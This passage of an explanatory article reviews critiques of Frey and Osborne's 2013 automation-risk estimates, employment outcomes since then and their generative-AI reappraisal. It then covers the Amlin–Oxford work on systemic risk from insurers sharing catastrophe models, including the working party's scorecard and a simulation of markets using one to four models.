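Other researchers soon applied the US probabilities to other countries and estimated, for example, that 35% of jobs were at risk in Finland and 59% in Germany. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected that employers usually automate some of a job's tasks rather than the whole job, and that people in the same occupation may do quite different work. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of these clerks have jobs that involve neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the probability was 92%, and only 4% have jobs that involve neither.

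Arntz and colleagues used an international survey in which workers reported the tasks they did at work. They matched the American respondents to Frey and Osborne's probabilities and estimated how these varied with each person's tasks and other characteristics. They then calculated a new probability of automation for every worker. Only 9% of US workers had a probability of at least 70%. The average across 21 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, was also 9%. A later study for the OECD found an average of 14% and a US figure of 10%.

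Osborne and Frey replied that differences between workers in the same occupation couldn't explain such a large gap, because a taxi driver or cashier does much the same work everywhere. Employers also reorganise work to suit new machines, as farmers on very different land did when they adopted the tractor. They objected that the 9% estimate used sex, education and income as well as tasks, which implied that a female taxi driver with a PhD would be safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven for decades. The 14% study avoided this mistake, but they said its linear model was worse at predicting labels it hadn't been trained on.

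Some independent work supports their explanation of the gap. Coelli and Borland, who are otherwise critical of the 47% figure, point out that the survey sorted workers into only 39 broad occupational groups, which hides many of the differences between occupations. *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021) attributes the gap mainly to the choice of model. Models trained on yes-or-no labels produce many probabilities near 0 and 1, and so a large high-risk group, while models trained on probabilities produce results that cluster in the middle, so few workers pass the 70% mark. Both kinds of model rank the occupations in nearly the same order.

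The 9% is therefore a poor measure of how much the variety of workers' tasks protects them. The objection is still sound, because if a machine can do most of a job, the employer may need fewer people but will still need some. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that their method did not capture this. Both headline figures also depend heavily on the 70% cut-off. Coelli and Borland found that Frey and Osborne's high-risk share would be 64% with a cut-off of 50%, and 31% with a cut-off of 90%.

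### How good were the labels?

The lower estimates also derive from the 70 original labels, so they don't provide an independent check on them. Coelli and Borland found several faults in the labelling. Frey and Osborne didn't explain how they had combined the experts' opinions. They labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the O\*NET description includes interpreting records to give advice, and some of the tasks require interviewing staff. By telling the experts to assume that data was available, they also left out the work of collecting it, which is an important part of many skilled jobs.

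The classifier's high score shows that the labels were consistent with the nine ratings, but it doesn't resolve these criticisms. If the experts had made the same mistake throughout, the model would have learned to repeat it.

Manual dexterity had a higher average rating in high-risk occupations (36) than in low-risk ones (22), even though it is one of the bottlenecks that are supposed to protect jobs from automation. Coelli and Borland suggest that this is because manual jobs tend to have low ratings for originality and social skills. Those ratings distinguished the two groups much more strongly.

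Some individual results are hard to believe. *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016), which tried to estimate each task's probability of automation from the probabilities for whole jobs, questioned the 96% for compensation and benefits managers. Human resources managers, who do related work, got 0.55%. Software application developers got about 4%, even though Frey and Osborne wrote in their paper that software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable".

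### Employment since 2013

Coelli and Borland also compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with changes in US employment between 2013 and 2018. They accepted that Frey and Osborne had not tried to forecast employment, and asked only whether the probabilities helped explain which occupations grew faster. Employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the others, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The full range of probabilities explained growth better than this division into two groups. On average, an occupation with a probability of 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of 0.

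Most of this relationship disappeared once Coelli and Borland took account of the older distinction between routine and non-routine work. Routine office and sales occupations grew by only about 1%, while the other broad groups grew by 11% or 12%. The classification that Frey and Osborne had considered inadequate therefore explained the changes better than their probabilities did. Five years is a short time to test a claim about a decade or two, but long enough to show some of automation's effects on clerical work.

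The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* covers 21 countries from 2012 to 2019 and apparently uses the OECD's own risk scores. Employment grew in every country, by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk jobs. In a 2022 article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel took occupations that writers on automation had described as vulnerable and compared their growth since 1999 with official projections to 2029. The comparison showed little sign that job losses were speeding up.

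More recent official projections do show losses in some of the areas where Frey and Osborne saw high risk. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) projects that total US employment will grow by 3.1% over the decade, from 170.0 million to 175.2 million. But it projects losses of about 762,000 jobs (3.9%) in office and administrative support, 298,000 (2.0%) in sales, and 100,000 (1.1%) in production.

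These projected losses are small for groups in which the 2013 model classed so many workers as at high risk, especially since the projections run to 21 years after the paper. But Frey and Osborne have argued that the bureau's forecasts lag behind technology, and its figures could prove too optimistic if AI changes office work quickly.

### The reappraisal after generative AI

Frey and Osborne reconsidered their conclusions in "Generative AI and the Future of Work: A Reappraisal", a paper about systems that produce text, images and other content. According to the university's announcement, *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* (Frey, 2023), they concluded that such systems had widened the range of work that could be automated but would also make many jobs easier for less skilled people. Creative workers might keep their jobs but face more competition and lower pay.

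They also revised their view of social intelligence. In 2013 they had noted that computers struggled to imitate people even in written conversation. They now thought AI might replace people in many online settings, and offered a rule of thumb that if someone can do a task remotely, a computer can potentially do it too. Personal contact and long-standing relationships would still offer some protection, and firms would hesitate to use AI for high-stakes tasks because it made unpredictable mistakes.

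They changed their minds less about creativity. Frey told Fortune (2023) that the technology was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs". He expected the 2013 bottlenecks to last for the foreseeable future "in the absence of major breakthroughs", but AI agents can now do so much software work that this condition has not held. Programmers can do most of their work remotely, so the rule about remote work has fared better here than the 2013 model, which put software developers among the safest workers.

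### Later research at Oxford

Frey also worked with Thor Berger on how technological change affects cities. The Oxford Martin School lists several of their papers among FutureTech's publications. "Technology Shocks and Urban Evolutions" is about whether the computer revolution changed the fortunes of US cities, and "Industrial Renewal in the 21st Century" is about new industries in those cities. These papers cover job creation, which the 47% estimate had left out, as well as job loss.

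Frey went on to direct the School's Programme on the Future of Work, which continued this research.

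## Whether shared risk models endanger the insurance market

Every catastrophe model has errors, and an insurer can allow for them by holding extra capital. The Amlin collaboration examined what happens when most of the market makes the same error at the same time.

Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers since January 2016, requires each firm to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Suppose ten firms meet this standard exactly, so that each has a 0.5% chance of failing in any year. If their failures are independent, two or more will fail in the same year about once in 900 years, and all ten practically never. If they hold the same policies and make the same errors, all ten will fail together about once in 200 years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a joint failure leaves none of the ten firms to take over the customers.

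Simon Beale of Amlin accepted that insurers had "largely escaped" the 2007–08 financial crisis, according to *Amlin and Oxford Uni probe modelling risk*. In *Blind Faith* (Leonard 2015), his colleague J. B. Crozet still saw a parallel with the crisis. He said that banks and rating agencies had valued mortgage securities with much the same models, and that when defaults went far beyond the models' range, "the whole market went at the same time".

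### Where shared errors come from

Amlin and FHI brought together academics and insurance specialists in the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party to study the problem. In *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance* (2015), the group traced shared errors to the models, the organisations around them and the behaviour of the people who use them.

A good catastrophe model is expensive to build but cheap to copy, so a few vendors supply most of the market. Insurers who buy from them have less reason to employ people who could find the models' faults. Competing models can also share errors, because modellers fit them to the same historical data. If modellers all fill gaps in the data the same way, for example by assuming that an unknown building is average for its area, their models may all misjudge the same kinds of building.

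The working party's example is the Thai floods of 2011, the country's heaviest in fifty years. They swamped industrial estates built on former rice fields. Thailand had about a quarter of the world market for hard drives, so manufacturers in Japan lost their supplies and claimed on contingent business interruption insurance, which covers a firm when damage elsewhere stops its own work. The catastrophe models left these losses out. Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, estimated its own liability at £1.4 billion. The market survived, so the floods are evidence that the models shared an omission, not that the market nearly collapsed. They also show that a second model doesn't help if it has the same omission.

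Regulation can make firms more alike. Under Solvency II, an insurer may calculate its minimum capital with its own model if the regulator approves it. The working party feared that regulators would look hardest at models with unexpected results. Insurers must also document their methods, which discourages judgements that are hard to justify on paper. They must use the approved model in their main decisions, which leaves less room for a second opinion. Official science has a similar effect on vendors. According to Leonard, vendors could sell a model in Japan only if it followed the government's view of earthquakes, which ruled out a magnitude 9 earthquake until the Tohoku earthquake of 2011.

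Competition adds to the pressure, because a firm that underprices the risk of a rare disaster can win business for years before the disaster happens and the mistake becomes clear. Meanwhile, more careful rivals must cut their prices or lose customers. Managers also gain little by departing from their competitors' assumptions, which they can find in consultants' surveys.

At the collaboration's first conference in February 2014, the ecologist Robert May compared the connections between financial institutions with those in ecosystems (Oxford Martin School, 2014). May and his colleagues had found that banks become individually safer by spreading their investments, but can all fail together if they spread them in the same way. The working party thought insurers might face the same problem but did not know how serious it was.

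The first behavioural risk is what the collaboration called the autopilot problem, described in a chapter of the same name by Armstrong, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014). Underwriters, who decide which risks to insure and at what price, lose practice at estimating risk when a model does it for them. Older underwriters can draw on skills they learned before the models arrived, but younger ones may never learn them. Faster reporting makes this worse, because a chief underwriting officer who once got a quarterly report with an expert's commentary can now call up the same figures every day without the commentary.

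People also tend to anchor, staying too close to the first number they see, which here may be the model's. They check for errors unevenly too, as Beckstead, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) discussed in *Biased error search as a risk of modelling in insurance*. Staff usually look for a mistake when a result surprises them. If high estimates look odd and low ones look normal, they will correct the overestimates and miss the underestimates, and the model will gradually become too optimistic. Firms whose staff have the same expectations will drift in the same direction.

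### A test of underwriters

Sandberg ran a pilot study to see whether such biases appear in real underwriting tasks. According to MS Amlin, as the company was later called, underwriters received the kind of information that brokers normally send and estimated the expected loss, sometimes with the model's output or the market price. They had either five minutes or an hour for each scenario. The researchers repeated some scenarios to see whether each underwriter gave the same answer again, and also compared answers between underwriters.

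The underwriters relied on the model less than the researchers had feared, tended to ignore the market price, and mostly avoided anchoring when they had enough other evidence. These results weaken the behavioural part of the argument only slightly. MS Amlin did not say how many people took part, and it had an interest in reporting that underwriters are skilled. Anchoring would do most harm with the rarest catastrophes, for which there is often little evidence apart from the model. A short exercise also can't show whether people lose their skills over a career.

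FHI's researchers then studied real underwriting decisions. In *The underwriter and the models*, Armstrong, Weick and colleagues (2017) used data on catastrophe policies that a major reinsurer had written since 2006 to explore how closely underwriters follow models and when they depart from them.

*So, you think you can underwrite?* (Pui and Feddersen, 2022), an article for actuaries that cites the pilot study, reports a survey based on realistic cases. Underwriters expected a colleague's estimate for the same case to differ from theirs by 27%, but the actual difference was as much as 79%. Such variation is expensive for an insurer, but it makes a market-wide error less likely because the mistakes partly cancel out. A shared bias is more dangerous, and Pui and Feddersen also observed one in underwriters' tendency to underestimate the chance of extreme events.

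### The scorecard

The working party had thirty members. Eleven worked for general insurers, six for FHI and the Oxford Martin School, and five for model vendors, including the market leaders RMS and AIR. The rest were brokers, a consultant, a life insurer, and one person each from the Bank of England and the rating agency Standard & Poor's. The members acknowledged that most of their experience was in catastrophe modelling for the London market.

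Their main product was a scorecard that an insurer could use to estimate how much its modelling adds to systemic risk. There were too few past failures to calculate how much each factor matters, so they combined three other sources:

- a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer questionnaires over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's
- FHI's "Oxford Metamodel", a simulation of how insurers use models, which the team used to estimate how much each factor changed systemic risk
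- the pilot study of underwriters

The white paper does not give the number of participants in the Delphi exercise or the pilot study, and it puts the detailed methods in separate appendices, so it is hard to judge how well founded the weights are.

An insurer scores itself from 0 (best) to 5 (worst) on each of ten factors, multiplies each score by the factor's weight, and divides the sum by 5 to get a result between 0 and 100. The working party illustrated this with a fictional company over two years.

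| Factor | What the insurer measures | Weight | Year 0 | Year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Share of data from reliable first-hand sources | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Data granularity | Share of data without the detail the model needs | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Model diversity | How evenly it relies on different models | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Model shopping | Share of models it chose on scientific merit | 9 | 3 | 2 |
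| Model market | Share of models with fewer than three suppliers | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Autopilot | Share of model reports too frequent for anyone to review | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Asymmetric error checking | Chance that someone checks a normal-looking decision | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Control of modelling | Share of the process under documented control | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Risk diversification | How evenly it spreads its business over different risks | 14 | 3 | 4 |
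| Market competition | Share of business where prices can fall far below cost-based levels | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **61.6** | **57.8** |

The weighted scores add up to 308 in year 0 and 289 a year later. Dividing by 5 gives overall scores of 61.6 and 57.8. The biggest improvement, worth 4.4 points, came from new models arriving on the market, which the company did not cause.

For the two diversity factors, the company calculates a normalised entropy, −Σx ln x / ln n, where each x is the share of one model or risk and n is the number of them. The result is 1 if all the shares are equal and 0 if one model or risk has the entire share. The company has three models, one with five times the influence of each of the others, so the shares are 0.14, 0.14 and 0.71. The sum is 0.275 + 0.275 + 0.243, or about 0.79, and dividing by ln 3 (1.10) gives 0.72. On the scorecard, an entropy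 of 0.8 scores 2 and one of 0.7 scores 3, so the company gets a 3.

The total is sensitive to how users round these values. In year 0 the company's business is split 12%, 13%, 13% and 62% between four risks, which gives an entropy of about 0.78. That is closer to 0.8 than to 0.7, but the working party assigned a 3 rather than a 2. Its scores are consistent with always rounding towards the riskier value, but it did not state this rule. A score of 2 would make the first total 58.8 and reduce the improvement from 3.8 points to 1.0.

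The weights matter much less. If all ten factors had a weight of 10, the totals would be 60 and 56, almost the same as before. This supports the working party's argument, based on research into expert judgement, that a simple sum often works well even with rough weights. The Delphi exercise, the simulation and the pilot study therefore had little effect on the result in this example.

A more serious problem with the entropy measure is that it uses only one firm's records, so it can't measure diversity between firms. If every insurer relied equally on the same three models, each would get a perfect score for model diversity, but they would all make the same errors. Results from the Oxford Metamodel suggested that diversity between firms reduces systemic risk.

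The working party advised against using the scorecard to compare companies or make decisions. It thought that using the score for regulation "would definitely be unwise", because firms would learn to improve their scores without reducing the risk. In his foreword, however, Beale presented the scorecard as a tool for both firms and regulators. Sandberg (2015), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, thought the score mattered less than the self-examination needed to produce it.

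The white paper also proposed that regulators and insurers run an industry-wide exercise that assumes a major model is seriously flawed. Firms could check randomly chosen results as well as surprising ones, and train staff to work without the model, as pilots practise landing by hand. The working party also wanted regulators to tolerate well-justified differences between insurers' estimates.

### A simulated market with one to four models

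Sandberg later judged the collaboration useful, despite its awkward fit with FHI. The successor project was at the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) at the Oxford Martin School. According to INET Oxford, researchers there worked with MS Amlin to estimate how much model diversity could strengthen the market. Sandberg was an external collaborator, and the project also included J. Doyne Farmer, who had spoken about agent-based models at the 2014 conference.

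In such a model, many actors follow rules and interact, and market-wide patterns emerge. In *A simulation of the insurance industry*, Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2021) model 20,000 properties in four regions. A catastrophe hits each region about once every 33 years and destroys at least a quarter of the insured value there. Insurers collect premiums, pay claims and dividends, and buy reinsurance. Before accepting a policy, an insurer uses its risk model to estimate its loss in a one-in-200 catastrophe, and it normally wants to hold twice that amount in capital.

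In the simulation, each firm uses one risk model. All the models are equally accurate, but each underestimates the danger in a different region and overestimates it in the other three. If every firm uses the same model, they all take on too much business in the same region, and a catastrophe there hits them all. With four models, only about a quarter of the firms are overexposed in any one region. Heinrich and colleagues ran the simulation 400 times for each number of models and used the same catastrophes each time, so that only the number of models differed. They counted the events that bankrupted more than 10% of firms.

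| Models in the market | Standard case | Without reinsurance | With half the safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 |
| 2 | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 |
| 3 | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 |
| 4 | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 |

In the standard case, there were 63% fewer large failures with four models than with one. The number of uninsured properties halved, about a fifth more insurers stayed in business, and premiums rose by less than 1%. Reinsurance slightly reduced the number of large failures with a single model, but increased it by 17% to 27% with two or more, because a failing reinsurer can bring down the insurers that depend on it.

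Extra capital reduced large failures more than model diversity did. In a market with one model, doubling the safety margin cut large failures by 81%, from 22,486 to 4,212, which is less than half the number in a market with four models and the smaller margin. Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria, which cost insurers $92 billion in 2017, fit this pattern. INET Oxford called that season a "lucky near miss", partly because the industry had plenty of capital at the time.

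The simulation assumes that the models' errors differ, and the benefit of diversity depends on that assumption. Real vendors use much of the same data and official science, and if four models all leave out the same loss, as the real ones did in Thailand, the market behaves as if it had only one. The white paper cites a warning from computing, where engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program, but the teams tended to make similar mistakes in the same places. Crozet valued a rough calculation by a different method because it was less likely to be wrong in the same way as the model.

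Heinrich and colleagues describe their results as coming from "an entirely hypothetical world", since they did not fit the simulation to data from a real insurance market. When INET Oxford announced the study, however, it presented the gains from using four models instead of one as gains for the actual industry, and called on regulators to encourage diversity. But the real market already had more than one vendor. In the simulation, going from two models to four still cuts large failures by 48%, but increases the number of insurers by only about 3%.

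### How concentrated the real market is

Heinrich and colleagues took their evidence on the real market from surveys by the Bermuda Monetary Authority, which regulates a major reinsurance centre. The share of firms that used a single vendor's model rose from 39.4% in 2011 to 59.4% in 2017. The share that used all three leading vendors (RMS, AIR and EQECAT) fell from 21.2% to zero, and by 2017 none of the firms used EQECAT. Judging by the percentages, only about 32 to 37 firms replied each year, so a few firms could change the figures noticeably.

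Heinrich and colleagues link the concentration partly to Solvency II. However, Bermuda is outside the European Union, and the share of firms using a single model had already reached 48.5% in 2015, before the rules took effect. Insurers may have changed their models in advance, but the survey can't separate this from other causes, such as EQECAT's decline.

It is also unclear whether the market as a whole became more fragile. Most of the shift came from firms that gave up a second or third model, which left each of them more exposed to one vendor's mistakes. But the share of firms that used RMS, alone or with another model, fell from 94% to 81%, because more firms relied on AIR alone. An error in the leading model would therefore have reached fewer firms in 2017 than in 2011, though it would have hit some of them harder. The simulation can't show which effect matters more, because each simulated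 firm uses exactly one model.
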